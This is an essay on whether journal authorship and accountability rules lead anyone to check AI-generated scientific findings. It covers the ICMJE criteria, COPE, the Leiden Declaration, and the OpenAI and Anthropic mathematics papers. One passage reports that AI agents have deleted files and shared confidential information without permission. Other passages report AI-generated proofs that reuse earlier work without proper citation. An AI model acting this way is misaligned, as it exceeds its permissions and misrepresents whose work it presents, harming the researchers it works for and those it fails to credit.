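# Authorship accountability rules as a check on AI-generated scientific findings

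## What scientific authors answer for

The people listed as authors at the head of a scientific paper, in its byline, answer for what it reports. If a reader doubts a number, the journal writes to them, and if the result turns out to be wrong, the correction or retraction stands against their names. Journals apply the same rule to research done with artificial intelligence (AI). Authors may generally use AI tools, but an AI system can't be an author, and the human authors are responsible for whatever the tools produce. AI systems now write text, analyse data and carry out long stretches of a study with little direction, so it matters a great deal whether putting a person's name on a paper leads anyone to check the results.

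Accountability here means that readers can identify the person responsible, who has to explain and defend the work and faces consequences if it fails. A byline also gives credit, and universities hire and promote people partly on their publications. Scientists have long claimed discoveries by reporting them. The philosopher Robert Pennock writes in *American Scientist* (2024) that the Royal Society used to hold sealed reports of discoveries so that scientists could finish their experiments without losing the claim to have been first.

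On responsibility, Pennock argues that a scientific author authorises a report more than writes it. He compares signing a paper to endorsing a bank cheque. The signature means that the signer has tested the protocols, data and calculations and will stand by them. He also separates causing an error from being responsible for it. Brake failure can cause a crash, but only a person, perhaps the mechanic, can be blamed for it. On this view, a faulty AI tool may cause a false result, but the scientist who signed the paper still answers for it.

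### From manuscript to correction

Many papers first appear as preprints, manuscripts that authors post on a public server before any journal has reviewed them. The servers screen submissions but do not send them to referees. The authors then submit the paper to a journal, usually through one corresponding author, who deals with the editor and should stay available to answer questions after publication.

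The editor can reject the paper at once or send it to referees, outside experts who advise on it. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), says the editor need not follow that advice and can reject a paper even after accepting it if doubts arise about its integrity. It also says the value of peer review is widely debated. Referees mostly assess a written report. Some editors want an independent biostatistician to analyse a trial's data before they accept the paper, while others only ask the authors whether outsiders may see the data. A journal can therefore publish a paper whose data no one outside the author group has examined.

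After publication, the journal again relies heavily on the authors. BMJ, for example, tells authors in its *Correction and retraction policies* to report any factual errors they notice in their own published articles. The remedy depends on how much the error affects the conclusions. Under ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control*, a journal publishes a correction and a new version if the conclusions still hold, even if a coding mistake affected the whole article. An error that invalidates the conclusions may call for a retraction, a public notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. If the mistake was honest and the science appears sound, the journal can retract the paper and republish a corrected one after further review. For papers more than about ten years old, an editor may reasonably do nothing, since the authors or the data may be unavailable.

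### The four criteria for authorship

The most influential definition of an author comes from medicine. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, a person has to meet four conditions:

1. They made a substantial contribution to the study itself, by designing it or by gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the paper or revised its intellectual content critically.
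3. They approved the final version.
4. They agree to answer for the whole work, which means making sure that someone properly investigates and settles any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part of it.

People who only raised the money, supervised the group in a general way or polished the English are not authors and belong in the acknowledgements. Anyone who meets the first condition should get the chance to meet the rest, so that a senior colleague cannot keep a junior one off the byline by never showing them the draft.

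The fourth condition, which makes every author accountable for any problem with the paper, is the newest. In the early 1990s the ICMJE asked only that "at least one author" be responsible for each part of an article critical to its main conclusions (quoted in *Is It Time for a New Approach to Authorship?*). ICMJE (2013) explained that it added the accountability condition because authors facing questions about misconduct had replied that they took no part in that piece of the study and that the editor should ask someone else.

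Authors aren't expected to be able to do every job on a paper. The ICMJE gives the example of a clinician who helped design a study and cared for its patients but cannot personally vouch for the statistics. That clinician should have full confidence in the co-authors who handled the analysis, and must agree to see questions about it resolved. In practice, an author answers for the whole paper by knowing who did what, avoiding collaborators whose work raises concerns, and helping when a question comes up.

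Read literally, the fourth condition obliges an author to respond once somebody has raised a question. It does not oblige each author to have checked each part beforehand, which is what Pennock takes a signature to mean. Authors trust their colleagues instead of checking the parts they did not do themselves. ICMJE (2026) went a little further in its January update, adding that all authors should be able to review the data behind the results, but this does not mean that they have reviewed it, and some authors sign without ever seeing the data.

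The ICMJE sets a higher bar for AI output. Its new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes humans responsible for reviewing anything they generated with AI and ensuring that it is accurate. Confidence in the tool is not a substitute for this review, although confidence in a statistician is. It is unclear whether authors can meet that standard when AI did the analysis.

The criteria also fit some fields better than others. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* describes growing concern about applying them to every field, because the work that goes into a paper varies so much between disciplines.

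### Contributors and guarantors

A reader cannot tell from a list of fifteen names who ran the statistics. To solve this, Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, proposed giving up the idea of authorship altogether. Editors were already arguing over his proposal in 1996, and he set it out in full with Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel in 1997. Everyone who took part in a study would become a contributor, and the paper would state what each had done. Some contributors would also serve as guarantors, who take responsibility for the integrity of the entire work, including the parts done by others.

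The proposal needs both a list of contributions and a guarantor. An editor with a question about the analysis can use the list to find the right person to ask. But with only a list, each part of the work could have someone responsible for it while nobody was responsible for how the parts fit together, so the guarantor takes on that responsibility. Critics worried that putting everyone under one catch-all heading would make it harder to tell who was responsible. In 1996 the ICMJE declined to rewrite its definition of authorship and conceded only that journals might require authors to specify their contributions.

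Some journals moved faster. In *Authorship is dying*, Smith (1997) announced that the BMJ, which he edited, would publish lists of contributors and guarantors, and noted that The Lancet had already adopted the contributor system. Contribution statements ended up supplementing the byline rather than replacing it, and the ICMJE now strongly encourages editors to have a policy on them. Pennock, who proposed something like film credits in 1996, describes the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), a standard list of research roles, as a descendant of that idea.

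These statements made it easier to trace work to a person. They did less to settle who deserves to be an author, because they do not define how much of a contribution is enough. A statement that someone did the analysis is also not evidence that they did it correctly.

Pennock's position is in some tension with the ICMJE's fourth condition. Pennock wants blame to follow contribution, so that a colleague who had nothing to do with the fabricated data does not share the fault equally, while the ICMJE wants every author to remain answerable for the paper. The two positions are compatible if answering for a paper means helping to find out what went wrong in it, and the blame then falls on whoever did it.

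### Who can enforce the rules

The ICMJE is a small group made up, by its own description, of editors of general medical journals and representatives of a few related organisations. It meets once a year to revise its recommendations. Its members include the editors of 17 journals, among them JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. Other journals can choose whether to follow the recommendations. BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*, for instance, makes all four conditions compulsory because BMJ, as a publisher,
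decided to require them.

It is unclear how many journals comply with the ICMJE's recommendations. The ICMJE used to keep a public list of journals that said they followed them, but it discontinued the list in April 2025 because many of those journals did not follow the recommendations and the committee could not verify their claims (ICMJE, 2025). The spread of predatory journals, which take fees and publish almost anything, also contributed to the decision.

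The other body often cited in this area is the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation founded in 1997. It advises its members, who are mainly editors but also include publishers, universities and research institutes, on problems such as disputed authorship and retraction. Critics regularly complain that it lacks enforcement powers. In early 2023, its leaders replied in COPE's *A time to review and look forward* that it is not a regulatory body and lacks the legal framework to be one. They added that they would welcome an agency with real powers.

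COPE can sanction its members, with measures ranging from a private letter through probation to expulsion. COPE (2019) acknowledged that when it expels a journal, it loses whatever influence it had over that journal. Its complaints process is also narrow. COPE's *Frequently asked questions from the Facilitation and Integrity Subcommittee* explain that the process covers only member journals and examines how a journal handled a concern, not whether the editor reached the right decision.

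In the summer of 2026 COPE brought back a Code of Conduct with mandatory standards for members, but its executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, repeated in an interview, The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), that COPE is not a regulator. She said that when a paper comes under suspicion, editors decide whether it is credible, while the author's institution decides whether the author is culpable. An editor who is confident that an article is unreliable should retract it without waiting for the institution.

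The practical power therefore lies with individual journals, which can refuse or retract papers, and with employers, which can discipline people. A journal can retract a false result while the author's university does nothing.

### Checking a text and checking a finding

A paper can cite its sources accurately and still make a false scientific claim. For example, a paper might state that a drug halves the rate of infection and cite a clinical trial that reports that figure. But a coding error in the trial swapped the treated and untreated patients, and the drug actually made infections more common. Checking the citation would not reveal the error. Somebody would have to examine the trial's data or run the trial again.

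Much of what journals ask authors to confirm concerns the text. Becker Medical Library's *January 2025 Scholarly Communications Round Up* (2025) reported a new ICMJE recommendation that authors should be able to attest that their references support the statements they are cited for, and should verify the references in a database such as PubMed or in the original sources. This check is useful because it would expose citations to works that do not exist, which language models often produce, and real papers cited for something they never reported, but it would not expose the swapped patients.

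Such errors can be hard to find. Pennock describes how an obscure incompatibility between the Mac and PC versions of Microsoft Excel hid some of his team's data from searches and corrupted their results until they worked out the cause. Proofreading the manuscript would not have revealed the problem. Verification means finding out whether the result is true, and knowing who or what wrote the sentences does not help much with that, since a person or a language model can describe either a sound result or a false one.

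### How a signature is supposed to lead to checking

The case for relying on named authors assumes a chain of events:

1. A person signs the paper and accepts responsibility for it.
2. That person knows what needs checking and is able to check it.
3. The authors disclose how they made the work, including which AI tool they used and for what purpose, so that editors and referees know where to look.
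4. If an error remains, somebody has a real chance of finding it and tracing it to the authors.
5. The authors expect a penalty when that happens, and so they check before they publish.

The last two steps work by deterrence, which can easily fail. Suppose an extra check has a probability *q* of catching an error, other people would discover an error left in the paper with probability *d*, and exposure would do the author an amount of harm *L*. Fear of exposure alone gives the author reason to do the check only if *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than the effort of checking. With made-up values of 5% for *q* and 2% for *d*, the harm has to be more than a thousand times as great as the effort. A severe penalty therefore does little if people rarely discover the errors, though even a mild one can be enough when a check takes little effort.

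Many scientists would check their work even without a rule about bylines, because they want to be right. The arithmetic includes only the extra checking that the threat prompts. Each step in the chain can fail, and the following sections cover them in order, beginning with who is allowed to sign.

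## The rule that an AI system cannot be an author

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, some researchers named it as a co-author on their articles. In January 2023, Nature's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* (2023) reported at least four such articles. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) suggested that at least some of these researchers were testing the limits of authorship to make a point.

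Journals quickly refused to accept AI systems as authors. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the Science journals, told Nature's reporter, Stokel-Walker, that they would not allow an AI author and that using AI-generated text without citing it could be plagiarism. The same month, the Science journals banned AI-generated text, according to Chemistry World. Nature's editors were less strict. Balospe's fact sheet, *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, reproduces the two principles they announced that January: no large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could be an author, and researchers who used one should document it. COPE issued its position on 13 February, siding with the JAMA Network and the World Association of Medical Editors. The ICMJE adopted a similar rule that year.

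Resnik and Hosseini (2025), in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, describe a debate over AI authorship and the use of AI in manuscripts. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it made a substantial contribution. At the other extreme, Thorp wanted no AI used in preparing manuscripts. Most journals took a position in between, allowing the tools but expecting authors to disclose their use.

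### How the wording differs

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, part of the committee's new section on AI, contains its current version of the rule. An author has to answer for whether the work is accurate, original and honestly done, and an AI tool cannot do that, so it cannot be an author. The committee also tells authors not to cite an AI system as an author, and it does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source. Human authors must credit sources properly, get permission to reuse copyrighted material and make sure that the AI output, including images, contains no plagiarism.

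COPE (2023) also says that AI tools cannot take responsibility, and adds that because they are not legal entities, they cannot declare whether they have conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. COPE holds human authors fully responsible for the parts an AI tool produced and liable for any breach of publication ethics. Its wording has spread well beyond medicine. For example, the American Mathematical Society's publications committee adopted COPE's statement in AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

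Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, leaves more room for change. Its policy, as Balospe quotes it, is that LLMs "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria" because nobody can effectively hold them accountable. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, leaves no room for change because it requires an author to be an "identifiable human being". Under its criteria, which the mathematician Michael Harris reproduces in *Quick clarification on authorship* (2026), that person must also have made a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility for everything in the paper. The ACM allows pen names as long as it has the person's real contact details.

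A few journals also justify the rule by citing limits on what AI can do. The Colombian journal Prospectiva says in *Artificial Intelligence Generated Content* that AI tools cannot start original research without human direction.

A change that undermines one of these reasons could leave others intact. If a legislature gave AI systems legal standing, COPE's argument about contracts would no longer hold, but its argument about responsibility still would. Prospectiva's claim is already doubtful, since some AI research agents, systems that carry out several steps of a study with little human direction, could probably work almost entirely on their own if their users let them. The ACM's reason would hold however much AI advanced, because the system still wouldn't be human.

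Philosophers have a further reason that has little to do with accountability. The editors of the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science base their policy (BJPS 2026) on the idea that philosophy is "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding as well as truth. On that view, an AI-generated paper could be entirely correct and still not serve the purpose of philosophy.

### The argument from accountability

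Most of these policies rely on some version of the same argument:

1. An author has to be accountable for the work.
2. Being accountable involves answering questions about the work, consenting to its publication, declaring interests and bearing the consequences if it fails.
3. An AI system cannot do all of these things.
4. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author.

If the premises are true, an AI system cannot be an author. Failing at any one of the four tasks disqualifies it, so the argument can still hold even if parts of it are weak.

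The need for authors to answer questions is probably the weakest reason for the rule. An AI system can explain an analysis, and one that kept its code and logs might do so better than a scientist who has forgotten the details. But the explanation may not match what the system did, and developers keep changing their systems, so a reader who raises a doubt two years later may be questioning a different model from the one that did the work. Still, publishers already accept some authors who can't answer at all. The ACM lets a paper list someone who met its criteria and then died before publication, if the estate or next of kin gives permission.

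An author has to approve the final version of a paper. A chatbot can easily generate a sentence of approval, but Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in Frontiers in Genetics, that this would not be valid consent. They say consent has to come from a moral agent making an informed choice in light of its own values.

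COPE's legal point is true today, but the law could change. Resnik and colleagues note that American corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years. A corporation can own a patent but still cannot be an inventor under patent law. So even if AI systems became legal persons, journals would not have to accept them as authors. The point about conflicts of interest is also weaker than it looks, since a human author could declare that the tool's developer has a stake in the result.

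The strongest ground for the rule seems to be that an AI system does not face consequences. It has no job or reputation that it cares about losing. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) remark in *Authorship Without Writing* that LLMs have no interests, so they cannot benefit from credit or be harmed by blame. The harm *L* that exposure would do to the author is therefore zero, and the threat of exposure gives the system no reason to check anything. A bad record could hurt the system's developer, but then the company would bear the consequences, not the system.

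Resnik and colleagues base their own case on Pennock's distinction between causing an error and being responsible for it. To be responsible, they say, someone must also be a moral agent with a relevant duty. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the blame goes to the parent who should have been watching, because the child is not such an agent. Resnik and colleagues place AI research agents in the same position as the child. They think acting morally requires understanding one's duty and being motivated from within to do it, which in their view takes properties such as consciousness, a body and emotions like guilt. They see insufficient evidence that current systems have these properties.

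They admit that this is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower standard. They don't rule out that a future AI system could qualify. But they compare treating today's systems as moral agents to giving an eight-year-old the vote because the child will probably grow up.

The rule probably doesn't need such a demanding theory, because we can reach the same result through the argument from consequences without settling what consciousness is. A philosopher who thought current models had some moral agency could still accept that a journal has no useful way to penalise one.

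### Human authors who cannot answer for the whole paper

The ICMJE made accountability part of its definition of authorship, but the philosopher Neil Levy rejects the premise that authors have to be accountable. In *AI Authorship*, a January 2024 post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, he argues that journals routinely list people who can't answer for their papers. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to assess the analysis. Levy says it is arbitrary to require machines to answer for a paper if journals don't require it of humans.

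*Responsibility is not required for authorship* (Levy, 2024), a longer version of the argument, applies it to medical research spread over many sites, where often nobody understands both the overall result and each component behind it. Some sciences also depend on models developed over so many years that nobody can now reconstruct how they came to work as they do. Some collaborations are very large, and Hurshman and colleagues mention a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modelling with over 15,000 co-authors.

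Levy then poses a dilemma about the ICMJE's fourth condition, accountability. If it requires each author to be able to vouch personally for the whole paper, a great many credited humans fail it. If it requires only that an author can get questions investigated, Levy considers it too easy to meet, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could do that.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. The ICMJE requires authors to meet all four conditions, as Levy acknowledges, so the fourth doesn't have to identify authors by itself. The coordinator would still fail for lack of a substantial contribution. An AI agent with access to the data might be good at investigating questions, but the fourth condition requires an agreement to be accountable, and a journal would have no way to hold the agent to it.

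Levy sees three ways out:

- Journals could drop accountability as a criterion, in which case AI systems could be authors and some already should be.
- They could enforce the ICMJE's criteria strictly, which would exclude AI systems together with many people who now count as authors.
- They could make each author accountable only for their own contribution.

Levy considers the last option the least disruptive, and says that AI systems would still fail to meet it for the foreseeable future, so the journal article is less radical than the blog post. The article gives a good reason to doubt that every author can answer for everything, but a statistician, for example, can still vouch for the statistics without being able to vouch for the patient care.

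Resnik and colleagues reply that somebody has to be responsible when data turn out to be irreproducible or an analysis is flawed, especially if a regulator has approved a medical product based on the results. This is a good argument for having at least one accountable person on every paper, but it does not obviously show that everyone listed in the byline has to be an accountable person. A reader commenting on Harris's post made this objection, asking why an AI system could not be listed as a co-author and the responsibility left with the humans, since the ACM already makes each human author responsible for the entire paper.

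One argument for the rule is that a machine co-author would give people an excuse. A reader who replied to Levy's blog post warned that treating machines as co-authors could weaken the human authors' duty to check what the machines produce. Another argument is that an entity that can't take the blame for a paper shouldn't get credit for it. Neither argument is evidence that a paper with an AI co-author would have more errors, and the worry about excuses is a prediction that needs testing.

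### Directing a model as senior authorship

A related question is whether the human who used the AI system deserves to be an author. Hurshman and colleagues compare two imaginary professors. Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, a thesis, a rough structure and representative citations, and asks for a draft. She reviews the draft critically, asks for changes, checks the argument and references, and signs as senior author. Jones does the same with an LLM, also called Charlie.

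Smith has not written a word, but she meets the ICMJE's conditions for authorship. Hurshman and colleagues argue that if she is an author, then so is Jones. Excluding Jones would mean excluding many human senior authors too. Their argument does not cover people who submit a model's output without critically reviewing it, because critical review is one of the conditions.

The analogy fits what the two professors contributed better than it fits their accountability. If a reader finds a problem in Smith's paper, the journal can also ask the postdoc, who agreed to answer for it. Jones has nobody to share the responsibility with. Hurshman and colleagues accept that she probably has to check the draft more thoroughly than Smith does, because a postdoc is less likely than an AI system to make stupid mistakes. They suggest that if Jones is careful, she may in some sense be more of an author than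 Smith.

The byline also hides the difference between the two papers. Smith appears last, after her postdoc, while Jones, who did the same amount of work, appears alone and so gets credit as both first and last author. Hurshman and colleagues see this as a practical reason to list the LLM in the byline, but they do not commit to a policy.

There are other ways to record what the machine did. Pennock, in American Scientist, would cite it the way film credits mention Panavision cameras. Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each AI research agent a tracking number, like the ORCID numbers that identify researchers, so that others could check whether a system tends to make a particular kind of error. This could help readers more than a name in the byline would, but it would not remove the unfairness to Smith as long as universities judge people by byline position.

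### When no human has done enough

Resnik and colleagues open their review with a scientist who gives a project to an AI research agent. Two weeks later the agent reports that it has collected and analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist revises the draft and tells the agent to submit it. If the scientist contributed too little for authorship and the agent is ineligible, the paper has no eligible author.

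They don't accept this as a reason to list the agent. In their view, the human should contribute more, ideally from the start. If the work is already finished, someone could still audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce the experiments. This is one of the few places in the debate where the authorship rule would lead directly to verification, since a person would have to test the result to qualify as an author.

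It would be hard to enforce, though. ICMJE says that authors should decide among themselves who meets the criteria and that editors should not judge this. The scientist in the story could say that choosing the project counted as conceiving the study and that revising the draft met the remaining criteria. Resnik and colleagues describe authorship requirements as ethical ideals that nobody can legally enforce. They were replying to critics who say that journals can't reliably tell human text from AI text. Journals could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, but ghostwriting was still unacceptable.

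They give scientists who use AI research agents three duties. The first is to oversee the agent as they would a graduate student or postdoc, staying involved throughout the study and expecting mistakes. The second is to disclose what the agent contributed. The third is to remain accountable after publication by answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting the record and responding to any allegations of misconduct.

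Some researchers will object that close oversight defeats the purpose of an agent that can work alone. Resnik and colleagues would rather lose some efficiency than rigour, and they point out that AI agents have deleted files and shared confidential information without permission. They expect that some routine work, such as molecular screening, could eventually need less supervision.

Scientists are held to a stricter standard of accountability for an AI agent's work than supervisors are for their staff's. Universities don't usually hold the head of a laboratory fully responsible for a student's misconduct, because they can blame the student. With an AI agent, there is nobody else to blame. Resnik and colleagues assign the responsibility to the scientist to avoid a responsibility gap, where no human can fairly be held responsible for a harm or error because a machine produced it.

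Holding a scientist responsible for an AI system's error is easiest to justify when the scientist skipped a review they could have done. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI in research without reviewing the output, and US federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for recklessness even without intent. It is much less clear how to judge a scientist who reviewed the output carefully and still missed the error, because needing someone to be responsible does not mean that person could have caught it. Resnik and colleagues concede that a researcher may not know every decision an autonomous agent made, and they call for clearer guidance on the line between negligence and recklessness.

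### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have had the same argument, although computers can sometimes check their results. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, after a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,300 people had signed it by about the end of July.

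The Declaration makes human authors solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and results, and for citing earlier work completely and accurately. It also reserves credit and responsibility for humans in the mathematical community. The justification is partly fairness to other mathematicians, since models trained on published work often fail to cite the people whose ideas they combine. The working group argues that AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

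Unlike COPE, the working group also recommends particular checks. It encourages authors to supply formal proofs, in which a computer program can check every step, where feasible and appropriate. It suggests that mathematical organisations could require formal verification in some cases, or have outsiders review a paper before submission.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, took part in the Leiden conference but had not signed the Leiden Declaration by the end of July. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines an AI system that reads the literature, chooses problems and solves them. Its solutions are automatically turned into formal proofs, so nobody seriously doubts them. He argues that a human would then have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. Thomas Hales, a mathematician who declined to sign, told Harris that he had the same objection. Both cited the counterexample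 to the Erdős unit distance conjecture as an existing case, and they consider an AI to be its legitimate author.

Gowers's case is a more serious challenge to the rule than Levy's argument that people often can't answer for a result, because in Gowers's case the result may not need anyone to answer for it. Even then, a computer can confirm only that the formal proof is valid. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper says it means, and the working group identifies this translation as a source of errors. That person could reasonably take responsibility for the translation, but it seems odd to call them the author of the proof.

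### A choice about what an author is

Harris argues in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* (2026) that neither side can win this dispute by logic, because who counts as an author is a matter of social convention. Harris belongs to the group that wrote the Declaration and agrees that only humans should be authors, but regards this as a political decision that expresses what mathematicians value and how they want to organise their field.

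Examples from particle physics support this view. Drawing on the historian Peter Galison, Harris describes how large collaborations wrote their own authorship rules. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that every physicist in the collaboration would be an author of its physics papers, and that the first paper should also include the engineers. A 1994 policy at DØ, a detector at Fermilab, required authors to contribute twelve hours of work a week, a figure that can't be derived from the concept of authorship.

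Harris also gives his own argument for the human-only rule, that an author has to intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof by chance, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he notes that after poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide tank in the Bhopal disaster, the courts spent decades on who was to blame, and nobody argued that the tank was responsible. These comparisons are less persuasive when applied to an AI agent that can plan and revise its work, and Harris himself says that his analysis is beside the point.

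Harris seems right about the first premise of the argument from accountability. Journals decided that an author has to be accountable, and the ICMJE added its current wording only in 2013. The rest of the argument can follow logically from that decision, but the decision can still have better or worse effects. Journals could reasonably keep the rule because it makes papers more reliable, if it does, or because it protects the credit that young researchers need for their careers. A rule could achieve one of these goals without the other.

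### What the rule leaves undone

Suppose two researchers submit a paper that lists ChatGPT as the third author. The journal rejects it, so they delete the name, add a sentence about the tool to the methods section and resubmit. The paper now complies with the authorship rule, but its numbers are unchanged and nobody has had to check them.

The duty to review AI output goes beyond the question of who can be listed as an author. ICMJE tells authors to "carefully review and edit" the output but does not specify what a careful review involves. An author might read the draft for mistakes, rerun the code or go back to the raw data, and only some of these would catch a faulty analysis. The word "edit" also suggests work on the text rather than the analysis. ICMJE does not require authors to show the journal that they did any of this. COPE makes authors fully responsible for AI output without telling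 them to review it.

The Scholarly Kitchen complained in 2023 that publishers had addressed whether AI could be an author when few people were asking, since researchers rarely want to share credit even with their colleagues. It thought the more important question was how authors could use AI tools in their own work. Publishers have since written much more about such use, but the legal scholar Agnes Gambill West finds in *The Uneasy New (Artificial Intelligence) Relationships* (2026) that some still leave authors to work out the details alone.

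In Hurshman and colleagues' example, Professor Smith satisfies the ICMJE's accountability condition simply by attaching her name to the paper. Resnik and colleagues would accept auditing the data or repeating the experiments as a way to earn authorship, and either would test the finding itself. Neither the ICMJE nor COPE requires such work for authorship.

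## Papers signed by a company or by an AI system

AI companies can publish without a journal. They post results on their own websites or on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, and decide who is listed as the author. In November 2026 Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model, Claude, as the author. In other cases a person has signed in place of the AI system, or experts have reworked its proof and signed the result themselves. The choice matters for accountability because a reader who doubts a result needs to find somebody who knows the work, can correct it and has something to lose if it is wrong.

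### OpenAI as the author

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and the company's technical paper had a single author, "OpenAI".

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts how the reason for this byline emerged in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). His co-blogger had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, then got in touch to say that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

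Bubeck's reason is fair as a point about credit, since the engineers who built and trained the model probably did more for the proof than whoever typed the prompt. But the people who prompted the model also checked the proof, so they were best placed to answer questions about it, and a byline that is fair to the engineers makes those who checked it harder to find.

Fortnow agreed with Bubeck about this particular paper. The closest comparison he could find was the paper on the discovery of the Higgs boson, whose author line read only "ATLAS Collaboration". But that paper listed nearly three thousand people at the end, and Fortnow thinks that if OpenAI ever sends its paper to a publisher, it should likewise credit everyone behind the model and appoint a corresponding author who can deal with COPE's legal points. Physicists also tended to settle authorship questions early. *Mathematics is not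 rational, really!* mentions that the Stanford detector team published its authorship policy several years before the detector measured anything.

Some publishers would not accept a paper signed only by OpenAI. The ACM does not currently permit collective authorship, so OpenAI would have to name human authors to publish its results in an ACM journal, as Harris points out in *Quick clarification on authorship*. Nine mathematicians signed a companion paper about OpenAI's unit distance proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. This gave readers of the proof some named people to turn to, but those nine answer only for their own paper.

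### Responsibility without authorship

Around the beginning of August 2026, OpenAI released ten more results and explained its position on authorship. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that a human who claimed authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent what the system did and what human intellectual work is. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The company wrote that "we take responsibility for their correctness", but attributed the arguments to its system.

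Under the ICMJE's rules, the people who get credit for a work also answer for it. OpenAI's statement separates the two. Harris quotes one of the people behind the Leiden Declaration, who called it clever and "extremely political" for OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and no credit. The arrangement is less strange than that suggests, because a guarantor in Rennie's scheme also answers for work that other people did. But a guarantor is a person, and OpenAI's statement does not name a person.

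The company also probably doesn't give up the credit, since the credit goes to its model and it sells access to its models. A commenter on Harris's post argued that a company that wants credit for the good effects of its software should accept liability for the bad ones, and wondered whether any AI company would agree to that.

Mathematicians soon gave the statement its first test. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. One of the ten results improves the best known limit on how densely balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said its proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016 and that OpenAI's paper presented as new. Miller called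 the pattern systematic and said it pointed to research misconduct.

In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated that the company took responsibility for correctness, said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates to the paper that week. Miller had complained about attribution and had not said the theorem was false, so a promise of correctness didn't address his complaint. COPE and the ICMJE hold authors responsible for both correctness and attribution.

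It is also unclear who would investigate a complaint like Miller's. For a paper by a university scientist, the journal and the university would share that job. OpenAI was this paper's author and publisher, and it employs the people who prepared it, so Miller's practical recourse was to complain in public.

Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was less critical of the people who prepared the manuscripts. He examined the result on non-sofic groups, which shows that some groups cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way, and traced its key step to ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. He blamed the publicity, which had described the ten problems as having had no progress on the main result for at least a decade. OpenAI later changed that wording.

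### Corrections at scale

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds more papers at once. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 372 problems, 63% of which the company said it had fully solved. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

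This is fast by the standards of academic publishing, where a correction has to pass through an editor. OpenAI had prepared for corrections. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that the company put the papers in a public repository with protocols for revising them and handling citations. A company with paid staff and a capable model can repair papers quickly once somebody finds a fault. It's impossible to tell from the 17 cases how many faults remain, because four days is not long enough for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers.

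The company has been slower to explain how it got the results. According to *A Modest Proposal*, an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI consults, asked AI companies to release such details. Ideally, the group would like companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs in the October release. The same ten came with a compressed summary of the model's attempts, which OpenAI called "reasoning traces", a label that Leech and colleagues consider spurious. Mathematicians can check the arguments in the other proofs but can't examine how the model produced them.

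### Claude as the author

Shortly after OpenAI's unit distance paper, Anthropic announced its own disproof of the conjecture. A reader of Fortnow's post commented that a paper now had "Claude" as an author.

A byline that names Claude shows readers that a machine produced the argument and, if they know that Anthropic makes Claude, which company's machine it was. It is the weakest arrangement for accountability, for the same reasons that led journals to refuse AI authors. Claude also has no authority to withdraw a paper, so in practice all responsibility falls to Anthropic.

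A dispute in biology suggests why this could matter. In 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had made a discovery independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a University of Copenhagen scientist objected, saying his team had been sharing its research with Claude and the new finding matched the team's work. To settle the dispute, someone would have to find out what material the model had access to and when. Asking Claude would not be enough, and Anthropic, which made the claim, is best placed to hold the records.

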